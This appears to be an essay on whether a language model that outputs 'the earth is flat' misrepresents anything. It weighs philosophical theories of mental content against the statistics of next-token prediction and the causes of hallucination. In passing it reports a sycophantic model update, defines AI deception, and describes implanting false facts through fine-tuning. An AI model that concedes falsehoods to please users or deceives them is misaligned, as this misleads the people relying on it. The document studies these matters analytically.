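# When a language model says the earth is flat: misrepresentation or good token prediction?

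## A false sentence from a system trained to predict text

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. Companies train these models on enormous collections of human writing and use them to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of their output is true, but some is false. When a model presents a false or unsupported claim as fact, engineers call it a hallucination, whether or not the model itself has got anything wrong. Whether it has is a question about representation, which philosophers debated long before language models existed. A representation is an internal state or a sentence that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Its content is what it is about, and determines when it is accurate. A misrepresentation is a representation whose content does not fit the facts.

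John Wentworth and Steve Petersen (2025) used the sentence "the earth is flat" as a test case for LLMs in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth works on AI alignment, and Petersen is a professor of philosophy at Niagara University. They were discussing interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Petersen pointed out that philosophers had tried something very similar with brains. They wanted a purely physical account of what a brain state is about, and they began with correlations between the state and the world. They got stuck on misrepresentation, because a state that means whatever it correlates with can hardly be wrong. One version of this difficulty is called the disjunction problem.

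Petersen then turned to language models and admitted he was somewhat confused about how the problem applies to them. If an LLM outputs "Santa exists" or "the earth is flat", he said, we can call it a hallucination, but only relative to our own understanding, much as a false sentence in Wikipedia is "only misrepresenting via us". But the philosophers were looking for a state that is wrong "by its own lights", without an interpreter supplying the standard. By its own lights, the LLM seems to be doing a good job of predicting the next piece of text.

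Petersen's remark is only a few sentences long, and Wentworth answered it with a different example, a network whose internal signal for horses comes on for a cow at night. The dialogue therefore adds little to what Petersen said about the flat-earth sentence. Petersen also said little about what a model's "own lights" are, which model produced the sentence, or what it was responding to, all of which depend on how these systems work.

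### How a model comes to output a sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $w_1 \ldots w_n$, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. They describe the model's function as answering which tokens are most likely to come next if the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. The shape of the earth affects the answer only through its effect on what people write.

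The computation runs through a neural network, a stack of layers whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer revises that list using information from other tokens. This lets the network link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

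Training has two main stages. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in a corpus, which often runs to trillions of words (the usual measure of error is cross-entropy). This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train the model further on curated pairs of prompts and responses, and then on human rankings of its responses. They may also train it towards a written description of the behaviour they want. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which plays a crucial role in training Claude and discusses the high standards of honesty Anthropic wants it to hold. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training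 changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, so the result is not a neutral predictor with a detachable filter on top. An assistant still computes a distribution over next tokens at every step, but its developers have shifted that distribution away from typical internet text and towards answers that raters prefer.

Software generates text from a model by picking one token from the distribution, appending it to the input, and running the model again on the longer sequence. Somebody chooses the method of picking. Suppose that after some text ending in "The earth is" a model gives "round" a probability of 0.9 and "flat" 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it never outputs "flat". Plain sampling outputs it one time in ten on average. A temperature setting, $T$, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T =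 2$ the probability of "flat" rises to 0.25, and at $T = 0.5$ it falls to about 0.012. The model's weights, input and activations when this token is picked are the same in every case.

### The distribution, the sentence and the internal state

One false sentence is therefore little evidence about the distribution it came from. The difference between what a model has learned and the particular samples people see is one of four distinctions that, according to Lin, public debate about LLMs tends to lose. A predictive distribution is accurate if its probabilities match how texts continue. If one in ten texts with a given opening continues with "flat", the correct probability for "flat" is 0.1, whichever token the software draws. For a thread on a flat-earth forum, the correct probability might be 0.9.

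The sentence, read as English, is false whatever its probability was. Reading that probability as a degree of belief would also be a mistake. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that nobody has a way to convert the probability of a string of tokens into a credence in a proposition. One difficulty is that the token "flat" might become more probable because the preceding text sounds like a flat-earther's, or because it is the first piece of "flattened at the poles".

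The model's activations might include a pattern that tracks the shape of the earth, or one that tracks the opinions of whoever wrote the text so far, or neither. A pattern that accurately registers the writer as a flat-earther can lead to a false sentence, and a pattern that has the shape of the earth wrong could still precede a true one if the software sampled "round". Millière and Buckner note that machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input, while philosophers typically reserve the word for something that can be incorrect. A pattern that correlates with talk of a flat earth is therefore a representation in the looser sense, but may not be one in the stricter sense.

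### Whose standard

Petersen's comparison with Wikipedia concerns derived content, the content that a thing has only because people interpret it. A server that stores "the earth is flat" has not malfunctioned, and the sentence is false because of how English speakers read it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats LLM output similarly. When a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, the output in itself is a string of five letters, and the paper's formal scheme separates such strings from propositions about the world. On a view that Millière and Buckner attribute to Lederman and Mahowald, outputs inherit their meaning from the human writing in the training data, so the meaning still comes from people, but more from the writers than the readers.

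Derived content is enough for many purposes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A tribunal can make a ruling like that without a theory of what the chatbot represented.

A system can be wrong by its own standard only if that standard would still apply if nobody read its output. Teleosemantic theories derive such standards from functions, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood and can fail at it. The obvious candidate for an LLM's function is its pretraining objective, and Petersen's remark seems to take this for granted. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. People infer that because pretraining minimises prediction error, a model only predicts tokens and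 so cannot, for instance, reason. They overlook post-training, and they mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

That criticism does not refute Petersen, because it targets a claim about what models can do. A model could do much more than predict text and still have prediction as its only standard. But the point about post-training also applies to Petersen's argument. Developers train assistants to give accurate and helpful answers too, so prediction is not the only candidate for an assistant's own standard. The Wikipedia comparison is also less close than it first appears, because an LLM, unlike an encyclopedia, has activations that compute its sentences, and we can at least look there for an error of the model's own.

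### Five cases

"An LLM says the earth is flat" can describe events that have little in common:

1. A base model receives the first half of a post from a flat-earth forum and continues it in the same vein (the forum post).
2. A user asks an assistant to play a flat-earther, and the assistant complies (the role).
3. An assistant answers that the earth is round, the user keeps insisting that it is flat, and the assistant ends up agreeing (the concession).
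4. Someone trains a model on documents that describe the earth as flat, and the model repeats this in answer to a plain question (the false documents).
5. Nobody asks for a falsehood, but an assistant supplies a made-up detail about an obscure subject, such as the birthplace of a minor botanist (the invention).

Petersen's description fits the forum post best. Pretraining rewards a faithful continuation, and "the earth is round" would probably be a worse prediction there. When the model plays a role, it can produce the same words, but it does so as a post-trained assistant, following the instructions of a user who knows what they asked for. Anthropic calls such sentences "performative assertions". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes them as playing devil's advocate or another character, and counts them among the rare exceptions to a personal rule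 of honesty.

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The news site DIGIT reported that if a user told ChatGPT the earth is flat, the chatbot would not correct the user and would reply that it is aware many people believe this. Such a reply avoids an argument without agreeing that the earth is flat. OpenAI came to treat excessive agreeableness as a fault. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Model Spec prohibits, according to *SpecEval* (2025). A model that agrees the earth is flat therefore fails by OpenAI's standard, but that does not settle whether its internal states still represent the earth as round.

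When a model is trained on false documents, its false statements come from what it learned. This often happens by accident. *AI Deception* (2023) observes that training a model to mimic human text gives it an incentive to learn the false claims in that text, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. Shanahan and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a model names France, the 2018 winners, as the current World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. Researchers can also teach a model a false claim on purpose, often by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, and the result is an implanted fact.

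The invented claim need not come from a false document or serve any purpose. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) distinguishes hallucination from deception, which it defines as a misrepresentation of truth that can lead the recipient to behave in some way, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The definition deliberately leaves out intent because researchers have not agreed on whether it is useful to attribute intentions to LLMs.

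Shanahan and colleagues suggest separating some of these cases by regenerating an answer many times from the same context. The answers will vary widely in meaning if the system is making things up, but stay much the same if it has wrong information in its weights. A deceptive character may also give steady answers within one conversation, but questions from other contexts are likely to expose it, since a deceiver has to fit the falsehood to what each listener knows. The test should distinguish the invention from the false documents. It is less useful for the role and the concession, where a change of context removes the request or the pressure that produced the false sentence. The proposal also concerns base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account.

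Because of these differences, one verdict may not fit all five. Even if the false documents leave a model with a mistaken internal state, there is no obvious reason to think the forum post involves the same mistake, since the model may have tracked the writer's opinions perfectly. And if predicting text is the only standard, the forum post is a success and the invention is hard to score, because there may be no existing text it should match.

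Several kinds of evidence bear on these cases. Theories of content have to supply the standard for error, because no measurement can show that a state is wrong until something determines what the state is about. The statistics of next-token prediction bear on how well a model can predict text while still outputting falsehoods. Behavioural tests vary the question, the context and the pressure on the model to find out whether a stable position lies behind its outputs. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can show that information about truth is present inside the model. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Unlike the other methods, training a model on false documents gives researchers a falsehood whose origin they know.

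## What lets a physical state be wrong

Smoke is evidence of fire whether or not anybody interprets it. The philosophers whose project Petersen described hoped to explain content in terms of relations like this, because a standard that needs no interpreter could belong to the system itself. Fred Dretske gave the idea its most careful form. On his 1981 definition, a state carries the information that something is the case if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is the case is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells his doorbell example. If somebody is at the door whenever the bell rings in Dretske's neighbourhood, the ring carries the information that somebody is there. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, the ring no longer carries that information.

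Information in this sense is never false. When a squirrel rings the doorbell, the ring carries no information about a visitor, rather than false information. But thoughts can be false, as when you think a friend has measles and she is well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that Dretske could not require a state to carry the information it represents every time it occurs, because that would rule out misrepresentation.

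### Why correlation leaves no room for error

Imagine a detector, some state inside an animal or a machine, that comes on 100 times. On 90 of these occasions there is a horse in front of it, and on the other 10 there is a cow at night. Most people would want to say that the detector means "horse" and is wrong about the cows. But the probabilities favour a different content:

$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{on}) = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{horse or cow at night} \mid \text{on}) = 1$$

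If a state means whatever it correlates with best, this one means "horse or cow at night", and it was right all 100 times.

Dropping Dretske's demand for certainty does not explain how the detector could be wrong. Suppose we instead choose the content that has the highest mutual information with the detector's state, where mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. If we add 100 occasions on which the detector stayed off and there was neither a horse nor a cow at night, the mutual information between the detector and the presence of a horse is about 0.76 bits. For "horse or cow at night" it is 1 bit, the most that an on-off state can carry. With a larger sample, we would only learn more exactly which combination of things the detector tracks.

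Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, named after the "or" in the unwanted content. It arises whether a theory defines meaning by causes or by correlations. For example, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If a state means whatever causes it, your cat state means "cat or crumpled paper", and you were not mistaken. The problem also arises when you make no mistake. When a friend's story about a dog reminds you of your old cat, the same theory makes your thought partly about stories about dogs.

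Philosophers have tried to repair the theory by counting only some of the causes towards what a state means. Dennis Stampe, who helped to start the modern debate in 1977, appealed to normal conditions. If only horses turn the detector on in good light, perhaps it means "horse", and the cows that turn it on at night do not count. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two objections from Fodor. First, the proposal does not explain why the content is "horse" and not "horse in good light". Second, even if the state means "horse" by day, we still need a reason why it should mean the same at night, when horses and cows both turn it on.

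Dretske tried to explain error by appealing to a learning period. A teacher shows an animal only horses until its detector has acquired the function of responding to them, and if anything else turns the detector on later, that response is an error. But if a cow had appeared on the last night of training, the detector would have come on then too, so we could equally say that the animal learned "horse or cow at night". If we rule that out because the teacher meant to teach only "horse", then the teacher's intentions determine the content, and we are relying on an interpreter again.

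Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, is that a state means the cause on which its other causes depend. Cows turn the detector on only because horses do. If horses stopped turning it on, cows would stop too, but horses would still turn it on if the animal learned to tell cows from horses. This gives the right answer for the cow, but an electrode in the right place could presumably turn the detector on even if horses no longer did. It is also hard to say why the cow's effect should depend on the horse's. The natural explanation, that the animal mistakes cows for horses, assumes that the state already means "horse".

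### From selection to misrepresentation

In teleosemantics, the standard comes from a state's history. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping blood, so pumping is the heart's function. The noise didn't help, so it is a by-product. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did and not on what this one can do. A stopped heart has therefore malfunctioned, while a stone that doesn't pump blood has not. This standard is modest, since it describes the heart's history and implies nothing about what anybody ought to do.

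Suppose the detector evolved in a fly whose larvae survive only on horses, and that the fly lands and lays its eggs when the detector comes on. Flies with the detector left more offspring than flies without it because it led them to land on horses, so registering horses is its function. When it comes on for a cow at night, it fails to do what selection favoured it for. A stopped heart also fails to perform its function, but a heart doesn't represent anything. The detector's function is to register how things are, so when it fails it is also inaccurate. Petersen, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, calls misrepresentation "just a species of malfunctioning" for systems whose function is to represent.

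The detector's responses to the ten cows now count as errors, although the correlations are the same as before. The errors could even outnumber the successes. If a wasted landing does the fly little harm, a detector that comes on for 10 horses and 90 cows might still be useful, and its signal would still mean "horse". Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says teleological theories have advantages over their naturalistic rivals in explaining how error and unreliable representation are possible.

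Selection need not take generations. In Dretske's later work, an animal's internal state can acquire a function through conditioning. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises the account, the state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some feature of the world, so indicating that feature becomes its function. Others have suggested that selection among connections in the brain, or among ideas in a culture, could also produce functions. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to join correlation to function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

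Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, has a version without the biology, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Mutual information cannot explain why a map is about a city but the city is not about the map, since each carries exactly as much information about the other. Demski's explanation is that the mapmaker changes the map to fit the city and leaves the city alone. On this view, a good match is not enough for content if nothing optimised for it. One of the replies to the dialogue gives the example of a murder mystery that happens to match a real murder, perhaps perfectly, but is not about that murder.

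Demski acknowledges that lying is harder for Demski's version to explain. A liar chooses words for their effect on the listener rather than their accuracy, yet the words keep their ordinary meaning. Demski suggests giving up on a single account of what an utterance means and distinguishing what the speaker optimised it for from the meaning a community of speakers maintains for its words.

### What the frog's state means

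A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches food. If it snaps at a lead pellet, it has misrepresented the pellet if the state behind the snap means "fly", but represented it correctly if that state means "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor argued that selection cannot decide between these meanings, because if all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to teleological accounts.

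The standard reply is that selection depends on which effects caused animals to survive. The heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This rules out mere accompaniments like the thump, but it doesn't settle what the frog's state represents, because both candidates helped cause the frog's success. Its ancestors got fed by responding to small, dark, moving things, and they survived because those things were nutritious.

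Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "frog food" and is false of the pellet. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run up trees when they hear one call and look up when they hear another. Each call is true when the response it prompts would help the monkey survive.

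Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured frogs for detecting it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state means, and the frog is right about the pellet. A frog can still be wrong on this view, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

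Millikan and Papineau argue that a state's function cannot be defined by what triggers it, because functions are effects that selection favoured. Neander replies that responding to something is itself something visual systems do, so selection can favour it. Nicholas Shea accepts Millikan and Papineau's point about functions, but argues that a theory of representation can also require a state to carry information about what it represents.

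Paul Pietroski devised an awkward case for Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures, and a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red triggers. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning towards the red of the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way", even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf and would not recognise one. If somebody plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk towards it. Millikan accepts the result and points out that if states could represent only what triggers them, a tortoise could hardly think "food this way", since it cannot see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the more natural content, "red", but it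 covers only simple perceptual states, so thoughts about hidden properties or about tomorrow need a further theory.

A related difficulty is whether the fly's state is about the horse or the light reflected from it. The horse affects the fly's eye only through that light, so selection must have favoured a response to the light as well. Neander resolves this by asking which response was the means to the other. Flies responded to the light in order to respond to the horse, so the state is about the horse.

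Whether the ten cows in the worked example count as errors also depends on the choice between Millikan and Neander. They do on Millikan's view, because only horses ever helped the fly. But if the fly's eye responds to any large dark shape, then on Neander's view that is what the state means, and the cows were not errors. A theory based on selection therefore also has to specify whether the content comes from what sets the state off or from what made it useful. Some philosophers would leave the content of the frog's state undecided. Papineau thinks that the contents of creatures without distinct beliefs and desires really are indeterminate, and Daniel Dennett sees no harm in indeterminacy here either.

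Another objection applies to most of these theories. Physical objects might turn out to have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour have always been wrong in the same way. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for this. A history of selection, for example, explains occasional errors much better than a universal one, because if nothing was ever red, no ancestor's success can have depended on something being red.

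### Swampman

Teleosemantics makes the content of a present thought depend on the past, so it faces an objection based on Swampman, a thought experiment Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Particles collide by accident and form an exact physical replica of Davidson. The replica talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But the replica has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so according to the theory, none of his parts has a function and none of his states has content. If he announces that the earth is flat, he expresses no false belief. Many people find this very hard to accept.

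Dretske answered by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Tercel, complete except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't broken, though we are inclined to say it is. If we can give up that intuition, Dretske thinks, perhaps we can give up the one about Swampman. Millikan and Neander question whether the Swampman intuition matters at all. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, whatever people were inclined to call it. On their view, content depends on history in the way that being water depends on chemical composition.

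The comparison with the car is the less convincing reply, because nobody thinks a car might be conscious. If conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato, and it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which already looks like content. Dretske avoids this by denying that Swampman is conscious. The comparison with water is more promising, but it supports the result about Swampman only if teleosemantics is the best theory of content in ordinary cases.

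### Structure, interpretation and prediction

Structural theories take maps as their model. A map represents a city because the relations among its marks mirror the relations among places, and it is wrong where they do not match, as when it puts the station on the wrong side of the river. This explains error without referring to what caused the marks. But such matches are easy to find. Three marks in a row mirror any three things in a row, including towns in another country and days of the week. We might say that a map represents whatever it fits best as a whole, but Demski doubts that this works. A blindfolded person who thinks they are in London when they are in Paris could have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is wrong throughout.

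A better version, which Shea has done much to develop, requires the system to exploit the correspondence. A rat that plans its route by running through a series of internal states will reach the food only if the order of those states matches the order of places in the maze. Whether it also matches the days of the week doesn't affect the rat's success. An error is then a mismatch in the relations the rat relies on. One can combine this view with teleosemantics by requiring that selection favoured the use of this particular correspondence. Millikan regards her own theory as structural.

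Interpretationists hold that someone has a belief when that belief is part of the best overall explanation of what they do, and that there is no further, hidden fact about content for a theory to uncover. Suppose a man walks to the fridge, opens it, and looks annoyed to find no beer. We explain his behaviour by attributing to him a desire for beer and a false belief that there was some in the fridge.

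Dennett illustrates this with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and if a metal slug produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is then moved to Panama and used to accept a local coin of the same weight and dimensions, that state is correct for the local coin and mistaken for the quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Most philosophers would say this is because the machine has only derived content, which comes from its owners' purposes. Dennett thinks we are in much the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners, and that where two interpretations are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. If so, even people don't have states that are wrong independently of any interpretation. An interpretation still isn't arbitrary, because it has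 to make sense of a great deal of behaviour at once.

Several replies to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explain error by what a state leads the system to expect. In one of them, a "horse" state that comes on for a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" is a fair description of what the state means. But if the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, the observer was wrong. This account needs no evolutionary history, so it would allow Swampman to make mistakes. It also applies easily to things that never mattered for survival, such as the difference between a star and a comet. Wentworth presented teleosemantics in the dialogue as one way of tackling the problem,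 but added that he did not necessarily think it was the right one.

As it stands, though, the "if and only if" is too strong. If a brown horse has been painted with black-and-white patches, an observer who correctly identifies it as a horse will still be surprised by what the torch reveals. The account may also be circular. We have to know what a prediction is about before we can call it bad, and an expectation of brown fur is itself a state whose content needs explaining. Circularity is easiest to avoid when a system predicts its own next input, because the prediction can be compared directly with the outcome. It is harder to see how to extend this to a claim that the system will never be able to check.

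Another reply bases the standard for error on future selection. If no ancestor ever met a cow at night, selection never had a chance to act against the response to one. But if a friend now points out the horns and the state stops occurring in response to cows, then on this view it was malfunctioning before. Millikan would not need this move, because on her theory responding to a cow is an error if only horses contributed to past success, whether or not cows ever did any harm. The proposal also makes a state's being wrong today depend on later events, so if the friend never speaks up, there may have been no mistake.

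### What each theory would need to know about a network

Using one of these theories to call a state of a neural network false requires more than correlations, including those a probe finds in activations. Teleosemantics requires evidence that training preserved the state because of what it registered. On Millikan's version, an investigator would look at the later computations that use the state and ask what had to be true for that use to improve the network's results. On Neander's, they would look at which features of the input the state responds to. The finished weights are not enough, because a network that got identical weights by chance would produce the same outputs but, like Swampman, would have no content on this theory.

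It is also unclear whether training selects individual states. According to one reply to the dialogue, a network could recognise objects perfectly with components for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement. Only the combination would then mean "horse", so a single component would not be wrong when a cow activated it.

Fodor's theory would need counterfactual evidence about whether cows would still activate the state if the network had stopped responding to horses. A structural theory would need evidence that relations among the network's states match relations among things in the world, and that the network's later layers use those relations. Interpretationists would need less information about activations and much more about behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the stability of a language model's outputs as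 the crucial question for attributing beliefs and desires to it. On the prediction view, we would need to know what the state leads the network to predict and what observation would count against that prediction.

All of them would also have to decide whether the error belongs to the state or to the network. According to another reply to the dialogue, later parts of a network may correct the mistakes of a cat detector that responds to raccoons. The detector's state could then be false even though the network as a whole had not mistaken a raccoon for a cat.

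## What success at next-token prediction shows and does not show

Petersen's suggestion was that a model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be doing well at its own job. Pretraining lowers a measure of error at that job, called cross-entropy loss. At each point in a training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and 0.01 costs 4.61. If writers in some context continue with the token $w$ a fraction $q(w)$ of the time, and the model gives that token the probability $p(w)$, the expected loss is

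$$L = -\sum_w q(w) \ln p(w)$$

Nothing in the formula depends on whether the resulting sentence is true.

### A good prediction of a false sentence

Suppose that on a flat-earth forum, 90% of the writers who get as far as "The earth is" continue with "flat" and 10% with "round". A predictor that gives the same probabilities has an expected loss of

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

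When nine writers in ten put "flat", a predictor that gives "round" 95% and "flat" 5% has an expected loss of 2.70 nats, about eight times that of a predictor that matches the writers. The objective penalises the true answer here, so training would push this predictor towards "flat". But the lowest loss goes to whichever predictor matches the writers, so the objective doesn't favour falsehood as such. A predictor that gave "flat" 99.9% would lose 0.69 nats on average, because one writer in ten puts "round".

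A model that accurately predicts what flat-earthers write may not be mistaken about the earth. If you know that someone is a flat-earther, you can bet that their next word after "the earth is" will be "flat" without making any mistake about astronomy, and you will usually win.

To do this well in more than one context, a network has to encode something about where the text comes from. Suppose half the texts containing "The earth is" come from the forum and half from geography textbooks, where 99% of the continuations are "round". A predictor that can't distinguish the two sources does best by giving "flat" a probability of 45.5% in both, for an expected loss of 0.689 nats. A predictor that can distinguish them has an expected loss of 0.325 nats on the forum and 0.056 in the textbooks, an average of 0.191. Training therefore favours an internal state that differs between text by flat-earthers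 and text by geographers. If that state represents what the author believes, it is accurate on the forum, because the author does believe that the earth is flat.

We can't determine from the loss whether the state represents that. A network could reach a loss of 0.325 on the forum by representing the author's opinion, while another of its states correctly represented the earth as round. It could also reach that loss by storing which words tend to follow "earth is" on pages that mention NASA and ice walls, without representing anybody's opinion. Or it could represent the earth as flat and geographers as people who habitually write "round". These networks would all make the same predictions, so they would have the same loss.

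### A good distribution and a bad sentence

Suppose a text about an obscure botanist reads "She was born on", and the training data contains no information about the date. Ignoring leap years, a predictor minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 days the same probability, for a loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.90 nats. Giving 90% to one randomly chosen day and spreading the rest evenly would raise the expected loss to 8.18 nats. The even spread is also calibrated, meaning that a day given a 1 in 365 chance turns out to be the birthday 1 time in 365. But the software has to output a single date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365.

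When the software samples "flat" on the forum, it matches what the writer says next nine times in ten. A sampled birthday rarely matches the actual one, so it isn't a good prediction in any useful sense, even though no better distribution was available. Petersen's description fits the distribution here but not the sentence. The distribution was as uncertain as it could be, but the reader sees only "7 March". The software can produce that date without any state in the network representing the birthday as 7 March, so the sentence could be false without the network having misrepresented anything.

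In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. We would expect varying answers if the model spread its probability across different dates, but three samples can't show how widely it was spread.

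### Why accurate predictors make things up

The birthday example is an extreme case of a more general result. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can use word probabilities to helpfully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to make up whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly produce falsehoods.

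The argument starts from how much of the relevant text concerns facts missing from the training data. Good and Turing's classic estimate of this share is the fraction of facts in the data that appear exactly once. If you remove one fact at a time, it will be missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once, so the fraction of such facts indicates how often the next fact will be new.

A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to claims it has never seen. (Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information and not tokens, because a crude model can have accurate token probabilities and still produce gibberish.) It can't tell which unseen claims are true, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Under an assumption that keeps any single unseen claim from being much likelier than the others, their simplest bound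 holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$M$ is the fraction of facts that appear once, $F$ the number of true facts of this kind, $H$ the number of possible false ones and $n$ the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

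The argument does not extend to the shape of the earth, which comes up very often in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles, since most articles are mentioned in several places online. Models do invent references, so there must be another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one.

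Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, later generalised the result. They compare generating a statement with a simpler task, that of classifying statements as valid or invalid. The test for this task draws half its statements from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half at random from the possible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If $E$ is the number of possible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above $1/E$. With $V$ for the number of valid statements, their theorem is

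$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the statements the model accepts occur in real text and how often the model generates them. If these frequencies differ, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

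The botanist example has 364 possible errors and one valid statement. The even spread gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. It accepts no statements, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

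A program that always answers "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because later training need not preserve calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise points out that a model can abstain when uncertain.

The theorem also covers models that are bad at a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute this to the model receiving the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that first writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. A simpler case is a model that sees only the last two words. It has to give the same probabilities after "She lost it and was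 completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" half the time.

The miscounted letters show that a language model can be wrong by its own standard, even if that standard is only prediction. In a text that counts letters correctly, the next token would have been "1", so a model that favours "2" has predicted badly. But to say that the model also falsely represented the number of Ds, we would need to know that some state in the network was about the letters.

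### What counts as a fact in these results

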